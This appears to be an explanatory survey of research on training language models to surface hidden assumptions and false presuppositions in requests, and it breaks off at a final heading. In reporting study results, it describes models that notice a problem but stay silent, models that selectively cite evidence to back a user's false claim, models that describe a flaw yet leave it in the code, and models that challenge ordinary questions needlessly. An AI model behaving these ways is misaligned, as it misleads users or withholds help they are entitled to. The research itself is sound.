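# Training language models to surface hidden assumptions in user requests

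## Hidden assumptions and the basics of training a model to surface them

When people ask a large language model for an answer, a report or a program, they leave out details that the model has to fill in to produce a result. The details it fills in are hidden assumptions. Researchers have begun to train models to point out these assumptions, either by asking the user about them or by stating them alongside the answer. The researchers mostly use standard language-model training methods, with different data and scoring.

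*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) works through one such request: "Implement a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token." The request seems complete, but a typical model's answer, fewer than a dozen lines of code, settles at least five matters that it leaves open. The code hashes passwords (scrambles them before storage) with MD5, an old and insecure algorithm, when bcrypt would have been better. The session tokens, which keep a user logged in, are random identifiers with no signature or expiry date. Sessions are stored in the program's memory, so a restart would log everybody out. The code raises a bare error after three failed logins, and it finds records by scanning through them one at a time.

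None of this shows up if the developer tries the program with a correct password and gets a token back. Wu uses "working-but-wrong" for code that passes its tests but goes against what the developer intended.

### What counts as a hidden assumption

Wu's definition has three conditions. Write $p$ for the prompt and $c$ for the code that the model produces from it. A proposition $a$ is an implicit assumption of the pair $(p, c)$ if

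1. $p$ does not state $a$;
2. $c$ behaves as if $a$ were true;
3. at least one alternative to $a$ also satisfies $p$ but would have produced a meaningfully different $c$.

Two versions are "meaningfully different" if they behave observably differently on at least one input that $p$ does not rule out. MD5 and bcrypt meet this test because they turn the same password into different strings.

The second condition ties an assumption to an actual output. If another model had answered the same request with bcrypt, that request-response pair would have a different assumption instead of the MD5 one. The third condition excludes choices that make no difference, such as variable names.

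I think readers should use the definition with some care in two places.

The first is speed. A hash map and a slow pairwise search can return identical results on every input, yet Wu counts the choice between them as an assumption, so running time has to count as observable behaviour. The second is triviality. A 32-character token and a 36-character token also differ observably, but hardly anyone would want to be told about the difference. Wu handles this by separately rating the severity of each assumption from low to high.

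People seem able to apply the definition. Two developers, one of them Wu, independently judged 111 candidate assumptions and agreed on all but one. But GPT-4o had proposed the candidates and nearly all were valid, so the exercise gives little evidence of how well the definition separates valid candidates from invalid ones.

A looser definition works better for requests unrelated to code. A hidden assumption is something the request doesn't state, that the model's output depends on, and that could reasonably have been different. The word "reasonably" replaces the severity rating. A request is incomplete, or "underspecified" in most papers, if it leaves out information needed to tell a good result from a bad one.

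The information missing from a request can be a plain fact. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" A model answers with the flight time from Venice, Italy, to Paris, France, but the user wanted to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas.

A hidden assumption can also be a preference. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a test request that asks which plugins for the note-taking program Obsidian can reproduce the database views of its rival Notion, and then asks for a detailed comparison of their strengths and weaknesses. Without the request for a comparison, a bare list of plugins would fit the wording just as well, and the model would have to choose between the two.

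Design choices are the most common kind of hidden assumption in programming, and even very small tasks involve them. In Wu's second example, the request is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line solution returns the positions of the numbers, though the numbers themselves would also have fit the request. It returns an empty list when no pair exists.

Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a user left something unsaid. Stoica and colleagues asked for a Java program to count occurrences of the word "The" in a file, and the program they got ignored capitalization. They didn't specify whether capitalization mattered, but a careful reader might have inferred from the capital "T" that it did.

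Wen and colleagues studied what people omit by collecting two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. They compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the last version added information missing from the first. Of those 176, 45% had lacked a limit on scope (a period, a place, a population), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer; some lacked more than one. The sample is small, and the method only catches omissions that the users later noticed.

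*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the explicit information in a request, $\mathcal{E}$, from the implicit information that a complete solution also needs, $\mathcal{I}$, such as domain conventions and fine-grained requirements. The ideal output is $y^* = f(\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{I})$, but a model that works from the request alone produces $\hat{y} = f(\mathcal{E})$. To get closer to $y^*$, the model needs to form an estimate $\hat{\mathcal{I}}$, by reasoning or by asking, and then produce $f(\mathcal{E}, \hat{\mathcal{I}})$.

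Wu's assumptions are what the model used where it should have used $\mathcal{I}$. The difference matters when making training data, because anyone with the prompt and the output can, in principle, list the assumptions in Wu's sense, but writing down $\mathcal{I}$ requires knowing what the user wanted.

### False presuppositions

Suppose the developer had written, "Store the passwords with MD5, since nobody can crack it." The resulting code might be identical, but MD5 would no longer be a hidden assumption, because the request states it. Instead, the request would contain a false presupposition, which is something untrue that a request takes for granted, in this case that nobody can crack MD5.

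Missing details and mistaken beliefs call for different responses. When a request leaves out where to keep the sessions, the model can ask, because the user knows the answer. But if a user wrongly believes MD5 is safe, asking them whether it is will only get the same belief back. The model has to check the claim against what it knows and then contradict the user, which requires factual accuracy and a willingness to disagree.

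Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this second skill. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims on average, and between 37% and 70% at the strongest level. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the effect of phrasing suggests that a model can have learned the relevant fact and still fail to challenge the user's false claim. A model trained well to ask about missing details could have the same weakness.

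### Going ahead, stating the assumption, or asking

A model has three options when a request leaves a gap. It can make an assumption silently, as in the authentication example. It can state the assumption, for instance by noting above the same code that sessions are kept in memory and will not survive a restart. Or it can ask a clarifying question, such as whether sessions have to survive a restart, before writing the code.

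Stoica and colleagues propose the last two as remedies for ambiguous prompts. In the Venice case, the model could ask which cities the user means and how they plan to travel. It could also reply that the *flying* time between Venice, *Italy*, and Paris, *France*, is an hour and fifty minutes, so the user can see at once what went wrong. Wu applies the second remedy to code, with a system that lists the assumptions alongside the program so the developer can change them one by one.

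Wen and colleagues sorted the behaviour of deep research agents into the same three groups, which they call Unaware, Assume and Ask. The label "Unaware" may be too strong. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous when told to judge it but still answer it directly, so a reply that doesn't mention an ambiguity is poor evidence of what the model could have detected. A single reply can also combine these behaviours. For example, a sensible reply to the authentication request might ask about storage, state the token format and not mention the token's length.

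Which option is best depends on how much trouble a wrong guess causes, and for whom. Stating an assumption requires nothing of the user in advance, and when the answer is a sentence long, the user can correct the assumption in seconds. This works much less well for a long report. As Wen and colleagues point out, a user who finds the mismatch only after reading the report has to work out what went wrong and reword the request, and then the whole search runs again. Asking a question first avoids that, but it interrupts the user, who may not know the answer. For example, someone who has never heard of password hashing gains little from being asked to choose an algorithm.

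### Three kinds of training

Stoica and colleagues remark that models may need further training before they will state their assumptions or suggest how to make a prompt clearer. After its first phase of training, on a very large body of text, a model has learned only to continue text. Everything developers do afterwards to make it useful is called post-training. Lambert (2025) gives an overview of the methods in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and three of them matter here.

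**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model to reproduce example outputs. Developers collect requests with the replies they want, and training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example reply, given everything before it. To teach a model to ask questions, developers pair the authentication request with a good question about storage and do the same for thousands of other requests. Huang and colleagues built such a dataset by giving a language model complete task descriptions and having it write conversations in which an assistant uncovers the hidden parts. The examples show the model what a good question looks like, but the method has no direct way to show that some other question would have wasted the user's time.

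**Preference optimisation** compares at least two whole replies. A person or an automated procedure marks one as better, and training makes that reply more likely and the other less likely. For the authentication request, the pair might be MD5 code alone and the same code with a stated assumption. The model learns what to avoid as well as what to produce. Some methods train on the pairs directly. Others first train a reward model to predict which reply people would prefer, then train the language model using that model's scores. This second approach is the original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so preference optimisation overlaps with the next method.

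In **reinforcement learning**, the model produces a reply or a whole conversation, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write the ideal question in advance. Huang and colleagues had a model question a simulated user, a second language model that could see the hidden part of the task. A question scored one point if answering it drew on that hidden part and zero otherwise. A score can also come after the user has replied and the work is done, so that it reflects what the question led to. The model may learn to raise its score in ways the designers did not intend. Under the one-point rule, for instance, a question about an unimportant hidden detail scores as much as a question about a crucial one.

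### Why scoring single replies can favour a guess

All three methods can just as well teach a model to guess. If the examples for supervised fine-tuning are all complete answers, the model learns to give complete answers. Scoring can also reward guessing, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains for factual questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it admits uncertainty.

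The same arithmetic applies when a model lacks the user's intent rather than knowledge. Suppose 60% of the people who send the authentication request want a quick demonstration with sessions in memory, and 40% want a database. A grader looks only at the first reply and marks whether it is what the person wanted. The in-memory version scores 0.6 on average, and a question about storage scores 0 because it contains no code. Giving the in-memory version and stating the assumption also scores 0.6, so this grader gives the model no incentive to state it.

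Now let the grader wait for the user's answer and mark the final result. If $q$ is the chance that the best guess is right, $s$ the chance of a right result once the user has answered, and $k$ a charge for the interruption, then asking beats guessing when

$$s - k > q.$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $k = 0.1$, asking earns 0.85, more than guessing does. If 95% of people wanted the in-memory version, guessing would earn more, as it should, because a question that nearly everyone answers the same way is mostly a nuisance.

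Hidden assumptions differ from factual errors in one way that favours asking. A clarifying question can get the missing information from the user, whereas "I don't know" leaves the user without an answer. A score based only on the first reply doesn't capture that benefit. Human judges who compare single replies may also overlook it, and Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why models so often presume an interpretation.

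## What models do with incomplete requests before such training

Before training a model to surface hidden assumptions, a developer needs to know how often the model already does it. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the training worked.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often incomplete requests cause trouble. The Stanford researchers analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in April and May 2026, and found "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user's progress toward a goal, in 49.7% of them. In 18.8% of the conversations with friction, the only source was that the user had left something out. In another 42.0%, the user had left something out and the model had then misread the request. Together, these two groups make up about 30% of all the conversations.

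The 30% could be too high or too low. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked each labelling instruction on only ten conversations, rewording it until the model's labels matched their own on all ten. Their definition of friction includes clarification loops, so a useful question from the model could add to the total, but a wrong assumption that the user never noticed would not show up in the conversation.

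### Building requests with known gaps

Conversation logs also don't record what the user really wanted, which makes it hard to say what was missing. Most researchers therefore start from a complete request and take something out. Wen and colleagues did this with questions from three collections of research questions, removing limits on scope, technical terms, stated preferences, or all of these at once. If $q$ is the complete question, $q_r$ the version without information of type $r$, and $a(\cdot)$ the agent's answer, the effect of the omission is

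$$\Delta_r = \mathbb{E}_q\big[S(a(q_r);\,q) - S(a(q);\,q)\big].$$

Here $S(a; q)$ is the score of an answer $a$ against a list of things a good answer to $q$ should cover. Both answers are scored against the complete question, so a good answer to a different question still loses points.

GPT-5.4 mini wrote the incomplete versions, and two of the researchers checked them and corrected some. To test whether they looked realistic, the team paired machine-written versions with first drafts by real users and asked GPT-4o which was which. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, only slightly better than guessing.

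The prompt's wording can also affect whether a model asks questions. If the prompt includes a hint that something may be missing, the test no longer measures what the model does by default. A prompt can also discourage questions by accident. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gave open models planning puzzles in which the user had stated only some of their goals, and no model asked a question. But the prompt included an instruction to name the user's goals, so a question would have been an odd reply.

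A good baseline also includes the complete requests, to measure how often the model produces unnecessary clarifying questions. Wen and colleagues report the rates of clarifying questions only for the incomplete versions.

### Research agents mostly go ahead

Wen and colleagues tested three deep research agents: DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, which run on fairly small models trained for deep research, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. GPT-5.4 mini classified each response as Unaware, Assume or Ask. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 responses (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92).

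With every type of detail removed, the responses split as follows, in percent:

| Agent | Question set | Unaware | Assume | Ask |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 87.2 | 12.6 | 0.2 |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 86.1 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 48.0 | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 74.3 | 7.6 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 73.1 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
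| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 54.7 | 32.6 | 12.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 92.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 84.0 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 80.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |

When only one type of detail was removed, "unaware" was the most frequent label in 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, question set and omission. No agent asked in more than 9.5% of these cases.

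With everything removed, the answers' average scores fell by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and the question set. The share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them did not change significantly, so a reader who checked the references might find nothing wrong. One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42.

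In most cases, a larger share of the words in the agents' search queries came from neither the user's question nor anything the agents had retrieved. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents were filling gaps in the requests with what they had learned in training.

Some of the omissions were harmless. One question asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema, and DR Tulu's answer got full marks whether or not the question included the words "moderate-to-severe". The agent didn't need to point out the omission, because the answer didn't depend on severity. The Unaware figures therefore overstate how often the agents made a harmful assumption.

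### Models that can ask still ask badly

Research agents rarely stop to ask questions, perhaps because their main job is to produce a report. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) studied a setting that invites questions. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of making decisions while part of the situation stays hidden.) They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on shopping, professional work and command-line programming. Each model talked to a simulated user that knew the full task but began with a vague request. For example, a user who wanted a particular toy excavator might start with "I need something to keep him busy".

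Each model could talk for up to 15 turns before committing to a task. After each turn, in a separate thread, it ranked 15 candidate tasks, including the real one. On average, the models ranked the real task first at the point of commitment in 22% of the shopping conversations, 28% of the professional ones and 32% of the programming ones. Picking at random would give about 7%. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better with more reasoning.

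Longer conversations did not guarantee success. GPT-5.4 usually committed to an answer after one or two turns, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took six to nine. In shopping, GPT-5.4 found the right product 12.9% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 15.8%.

Dai and colleagues then had 50 people, recruited online, play the assistant. These people found the right product 48% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the 22–32% for the models, because the people did only shopping, with five products, and their simulated users began with much more specific requests. On the same five products, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%. The standard errors are 7 points for the people and 6 for GLM-5.1, so the people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be chance. Their lead over the median model is more convincing, although it varied a lot by product. Almost every model found the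 dog treats more often than the people did, and almost none ever found the travel mug.

In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the models transcripts of conversations led by people and asked them to pick the product. The median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could work out what the user wanted more often when someone else had asked the questions, so in this setting their weakness was mostly in asking questions.

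### Not noticing, and noticing without saying

When a model proceeds with an incomplete request without flagging the gap, it may have missed the gap, or it may have detected it but not mentioned it. The Unaware label doesn't fully separate these cases, even though Wen and colleagues looked at the agents' written reasoning as well as their answers.

Su and Cardie separated the two by giving ten models the same questions twice. They took 1,000 short factual questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators had marked the questions with more than one reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Each model first answered the questions normally and then, separately, judged whether each one was ambiguous. The results for four of the models, in percent and without any retrieved documents, were:

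| Model | Judged ambiguous, when it was | Judged ambiguous, when it was clear | Asked, when ambiguous | Asked, when clear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

GPT-4o judged 80% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous but asked about only 0.5% of them. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing". But GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, and across all ten models the two rates differed by at most 24 points. This suggests that the models knew less than it seems. They may partly have been inclined to say yes when a prompt raised the possibility of ambiguity. The models are also old, and newer ones may judge better.

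Evidence from inside models supports the idea that a model can detect a problem with a request without mentioning it. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that have no answer, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. Models often answered anyway, even though a single direction in their hidden states (the numbers a model computes as it reads) separated the impossible questions from the answerable ones. Pushing the hidden states along that direction changed how often the models treated a question as invalid. The models therefore had a usable signal before they began to write, but mostly failed to act on it. However, a request with a missing detail is a different problem from a question with no answer, and a missing preference may leave a much fainter signal.

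Of the reasoning models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged false presuppositions most often and GPT-OSS 20B least often. Turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy by only 2–11%. The researchers also read 240 failures by GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning but then supported the false claim in its answer.

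In 82% of those cases, the model made small factual mistakes while gathering support for the claim, then built on them in later steps. So although these models seem to have noticed a problem without mentioning it, some may have dropped their doubt instead of hiding it. The omission looked more deliberate in the 43% of cases where the reasoning showed the model picking out supportive evidence, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts.

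### Saying it without fixing it

The newest models are better at raising problems, but they don't always act on them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models on writing code to predict risk. In one task, a child-welfare hotline has to decide which reports to investigate, so it needs to know how likely a child is to come to harm if it does nothing. Its records include children who got help after an investigation, and that help may have kept them safe. Code that learns from all the records will treat similar children as low-risk. The hidden assumption is that past outcomes show what happens without help. One fix is to train only on the records of children the hotline did not investigate.

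The researchers made 9,240 requests about child welfare, healthcare and job training, using seven versions of the prompt. When the prompt gave no hint of the problem, the six models they tested in August 2026 handled it correctly in 20% of job training responses and in none of the child welfare or healthcare responses. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, handled it correctly in 78% of responses for job training, 23% for child welfare and 2% for healthcare. The job training data are well known among researchers who study cause and effect, which may have helped the models.

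Many of the newer models' responses described the problem in the explanation but left it in the code. This happened in 57% of the child-welfare responses, 40% of the healthcare ones and 14% of the employment ones. In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, the response explicitly stated that the code did not estimate the outcome without intervention. This is a stated assumption, so a user who reads the explanation can ask for a correction, but one who copies only the code still gets the faulty predictions.

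When the request described how the intervention affects outcomes and how the hotline, hospital or job programme would use the predictions, the newer models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses, compared with roughly half for the older models. The newer models could evidently already use the method but needed the request to include a reason for using it.

The models stated assumptions less often. One version of the prompt told them to train only on people who had received no intervention. This method gives the right answer only under certain assumptions. One is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who got help would not have fared systematically better or worse without it than the rest. When their code followed the instruction correctly, the older models named at least one such assumption in 2.4% of responses (13 of 534) and the newer ones in 21.1% (95 of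 450). Opus 5.5 produced 29 of the 54 child-welfare responses that named one, out of 30 attempts. The prompt may partly explain the low rates, because a user who specifies the method can seem to know its assumptions already.

### Why the two failures need different training

If a model detects a fraction $n$ of the important gaps in requests and mentions a fraction $d$ of those it detects, it surfaces a fraction $n \times d$ of the important gaps. That fraction can be low because either $n$ or $d$ is low, and training that raises one may not raise the other.

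A model with a low $n$ has to learn which missing details would change the result. It needs examples from the relevant field that include both incomplete requests with the gaps marked and complete requests. Rewarding such a model for asking more would mostly teach it to ask at random. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, and encouraging it to ask more would not have fixed that by itself.

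A model with a high $n$ and a low $d$ already has the information but seldom shares it, so it makes more sense to train it on comparisons between responses, or on a score that rewards raising the right gap. Su and Cardie argue for rewards of this kind. But raising $d$ alone risks adding unnecessary questions. If GPT-4o had asked about every question it judged ambiguous, it would have asked about 80% of the ambiguous questions and also 62% of the clear ones.

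Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping task with reinforcement learning, using a score that rewarded ranking the right product highly and penalized each turn. Training reduced the model's unwarranted confidence much more than it improved its ability to find out what the user wanted. The share of conversations in which the model was confident and wrong fell from 53% to 19%, while the share in which it identified the right product rose only from 15% to 24%.

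A developer can estimate $n$ and $d$ by running each request twice, once normally and once with an instruction to list whatever is missing. For a request to build a login system, a model might write the code without comment but, when told to look for gaps, point out that the user didn't specify where to store the sessions. In that case, training it to mention such gaps unprompted would probably help. If the model lists only trivia such as variable names when told to look, it first has to learn what to look for.

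## Breaking a request down to find its assumptions

If a developer only tells a model to list whatever is missing, the model still has to work out where to look. Decomposition gives it a procedure with four steps:

1. List the parts that a finished result needs.
2. Mark the parts that the request already settles.
3. For each remaining part, write down a default and a realistic alternative.
4. Keep the parts where switching to the alternative would change the result.

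Researchers have written prompts for each of these four steps, though usually not for all of them at once. The prompts in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) cover the first two. A language model takes one outcome at a time from a conversation and breaks it into requirements, each of which an outsider must be able to mark as pass or fail. It then labels each requirement explicit or implicit. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) splits a complete specification in a similar way and gives each detail a yes/no check, so researchers can remove details and know exactly what they removed.

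For steps three and four, *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes a method for customer-service agents. One prompt produces a plausible reading of what the customer wants, and another produces the agent's next action under that reading. If every reading leads to the same action, the ambiguity doesn't matter yet. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) includes the fourth step in the model's instructions. The model may give up to five interpretations of a question, which "should lead to meaningfully different answers". The model has to judge whether the answers differ, whereas with code a developer can often run both versions and compare the results.

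### Two numbers that add up to a target

Wu's short programming example shows the procedure at work. The request specifies a list of integers and a target value, and asks for "two numbers that add up to the target". A finished function needs an input, a test for a valid pair, a format for the answer, a rule for lists with several valid pairs, a rule for lists with none, and a way of searching. The request settles the input and the test. The rest is open, and GPT-4o's code fills it in as follows (positions count from zero):

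| Open part | GPT-4o's default | Realistic alternative | Where the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Positions in the list | The numbers themselves | [3, 8, 5, 7], target 12: positions 2 and 3, or numbers 5 and 7 |
| Several pairs | First pair found | Every pair | [1, 9, 4, 6], target 10: one pair or two |
| No pair | Empty list | An error | [1, 2], target 10 |
| Search method | Hash map (fast, uses more memory) | Compare every pair (slow, uses little memory) | Long lists |

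The rule for lists with no pair matters when another program calls the function. If that program is written to handle an error when there is no pair, it will treat the empty list as a success and continue.

The search method matters mainly for speed and memory. On a list of 100,000 numbers, checking every pair can take about five billion comparisons. The hash map needs only one pass through the list but may have to store nearly all the numbers. For a list of ten numbers, the choice doesn't matter. Step four therefore depends on what the user will do with the result, which the request may not mention either.

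If step one leaves out a part of the request, the fourth step can't add it. Wu's list, for example, doesn't include whether the function may use the same number twice. Given [5, 1] and a target of 10, a badly written function could add the 5 to itself. The phrase "two numbers" probably rules this out, but a developer might still want to know how the code handles it.

### How AssumptionMiner extracts assumptions

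Wu's AssumptionMiner starts from code that a model has already written. A language model, which need not be the one that wrote the code, gets the request and the code in a single two-phase prompt. In the "reason" phase, it lists every design decision in the code that the request doesn't require and names at least one realistic alternative to each. In the "format" phase, it turns each decision into a record with a category, a description, a reason for the choice, the alternatives, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a severity. Other software can then sort the records or show them to the developer.

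There are six categories:

| Category | What it covers | Share of tasks | Assumptions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Input validation | What the caller has to supply, such as a non-empty list | 86% | 203 |
| Data format | The type and structure of the output | 75% | 143 |
| Error policy | How the code signals failure | 81% | 166 |
| Persistence | Where and how the code stores data | 4% | 8 |
| Performance | Algorithms, data structures, caching | 76% | 151 |
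| Security | Passwords, encryption, access control | 3% | 5 |

In the two-numbers example, returning positions is a data-format assumption and using a hash map is a performance assumption. Wu classifies both the rule for several pairs and the rule for no pair as error policy.

The figures in the table come from Wu's benchmark of 180 Python tasks, which average about 11 lines of code and 3.8 assumptions each. HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short programming exercises, supplied 150 of the tasks, and the other 30 are new. GPT-4o wrote the reference list of 676 assumptions using the same two-phase prompt. People checked the assumptions for the 30 new tasks and kept 109. Nobody checked the other 567, so the scores mostly measure agreement with GPT-4o.

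Wu reports these scores as F1, which combines precision (the share of listed assumptions that match the reference) and recall (the share of reference assumptions that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{\text{number listed} + \text{number in the reference}}.$$

In preliminary tests on the 30 new tasks, the two-phase prompt scored 0.59, and prompting the model to reason step by step scored 0.56. Simply asking the model for its assumptions scored 0.41, and asking which questions it would put to the user before coding scored 0.37. The two-phase prompt had an advantage because GPT-4o had used it to write the reference. A question about a choice not reflected in the code also counts as a mistake, even if the user would have found it useful.

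Persistence and security are the hardest categories for AssumptionMiner, although the evidence is only 13 assumptions, all from the new tasks. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the extractor, F1 was 0.50 for security and 0.67 for persistence, compared with 0.85 for performance. An extractor can easily miss the storage assumption in a line like `users = {}`, which keeps the user records in memory but has no name that refers to storage.

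### Why F1 falls from 0.816 to 0.66

AssumptionMiner's best result without GPT-4o came from combining the records of two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. The combination scored 0.816, while a program that only read the comments in the code scored 0.225.

The 0.816 is based on a lenient rule that counts an extracted assumption as correct if the reference for that task has an unmatched assumption in the same category. In the two-numbers task, "returns a list instead of a tuple" would match "returns positions instead of the numbers", because both concern data format.

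Four of the six categories are so common that guessing does well under this rule. Suppose a program ignored the code and always listed one assumption each for input validation, data format, error policy and performance. Over 180 tasks it would list 720 assumptions. Going by the shares in the table, about 572 of them would match, which gives

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2 \times 572}{720 + 676} \approx 0.82.$$

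This is as good as the two open models combined, so the lenient score gives little evidence that the open models identified particular decisions in the code. GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.884, but it also wrote the reference. The combination method also keeps at most one record per category, so it could never include both the several-pairs rule and the no-pair rule in the two-numbers task.

Wu's stricter rule also requires the two descriptions to be about the same decision. A program converts each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a pair can match only if the similarity between the two lists is at least 0.56. Under this rule the combined models score 0.662. The F1 formula implies that they listed 689 assumptions and that their matches fell from about 557 to about 452, so nearly one in five of the lenient matches had the right category but apparently the wrong decision.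 The blind guesser would lose nearly all its matches, since its guesses aren't based on what the code does.

The strict score is approximate. Wu chose the 0.56 threshold using 30 pairs that an author had judged by hand, and the threshold matched those judgements on 24 of them. The combined models also didn't produce their own descriptions, so Wu reconstructed them from the extracted code. The reconstruction doesn't explain the whole drop, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote its own descriptions and its score still fell from 0.774 to 0.654.

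A developer who used these records as training labels would have to check them first. Under the strict rule, about a third of the assumptions the combined models listed match nothing in the reference. Some of those may be real assumptions that GPT-4o missed and others may be mistakes, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

### Checking what a question takes for granted

Decomposition can also help find false presuppositions. The question "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" presupposes that she was his mother. Usually, a model extracts each presupposition as a separate statement, checks whether it is true, and then either answers the question or corrects it. A default and an alternative don't help here because the model has to judge each statement true or false.

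Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that this kind of checking can make a model worse at ordinary questions. They tested several methods on four sets of questions, some with false presuppositions and some without. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models tested, marked all the answers from 1 to 5, including its own. To get full marks on a question with a false presupposition, a model had to explain clearly and correctly what was wrong. On an ordinary question, it only had to answer without challenging the question, so the mark doesn't show whether the answer was right.

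One of the sets was Cancer-Myth, which contains questions about cancer that a language model wrote and physicians checked. The table gives the percentage of answers from Gemini 3 Flash that got full marks when it had no documents to consult:

| Method | False presupposition | Ordinary question |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer directly | 29 | 100 |
| Extract presuppositions and check each | 57 | 63 |
| First decide whether the question contains a false assumption | 92 | 5 |
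| Use an instruction optimised on false-presupposition questions | 97 | 21 |
| Use an instruction optimised on both kinds | 50 | 96 |

Extracting and checking presuppositions nearly doubled the share of answers given full marks on false-presupposition questions but lowered it by 37 percentage points on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false presuppositions in about 13. If 100 cancer questions had the same mix, checking would produce about four more full-mark answers to the 13 questions with false presuppositions and about 32 fewer to the other 87. The sample is small, and patients' questions about cancer may well contain false presuppositions more often than ordinary chats do. But checking would raise the average mark only if more than about half of all questions had a false presupposition.

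The main weakness was in checking whether presuppositions were true. Given presuppositions that people had already identified, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Web search didn't help (36 of 116), and turning on reasoning made the result worse (25 of 116). But Gemini accepted 74% of the true presuppositions in Syn-QA², a set of simple factual questions that includes the one about Anne Frank.

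Wang and colleagues conclude that models tend to reject statements they can't verify. Their prompt may have encouraged this by requiring a one-word answer, "true" or "false", so the model couldn't say it was unsure. One wrong rejection was enough to spoil an answer, because the pipeline then prompted the model to correct the user. Similarly, Su and Cardie found that models called many clear questions ambiguous when told to judge them.

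The last two rows of the table show a possible remedy. In both, a language model repeatedly rewrote Gemini's instruction and kept the versions that scored well. When only false-presupposition questions counted toward the score, the final instruction made Gemini challenge almost everything. When ordinary questions counted too, Gemini gave full-mark corrections to 50% of the false-presupposition questions, up from 29%, and still got full marks on 96% of the ordinary ones. Weighted by the 13% estimate, its average mark was about the same as for direct answering.

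Fine-tuning a model to catch false presuppositions can go badly wrong without suitable ordinary examples. The training data for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, contained cancer questions with false presuppositions, but its ordinary questions came from a different dataset of science questions. After training, the model got the lowest mark on every ordinary cancer question in the test, probably because it had learned to object to questions about cancer.

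### Did the model act on the assumption it listed?

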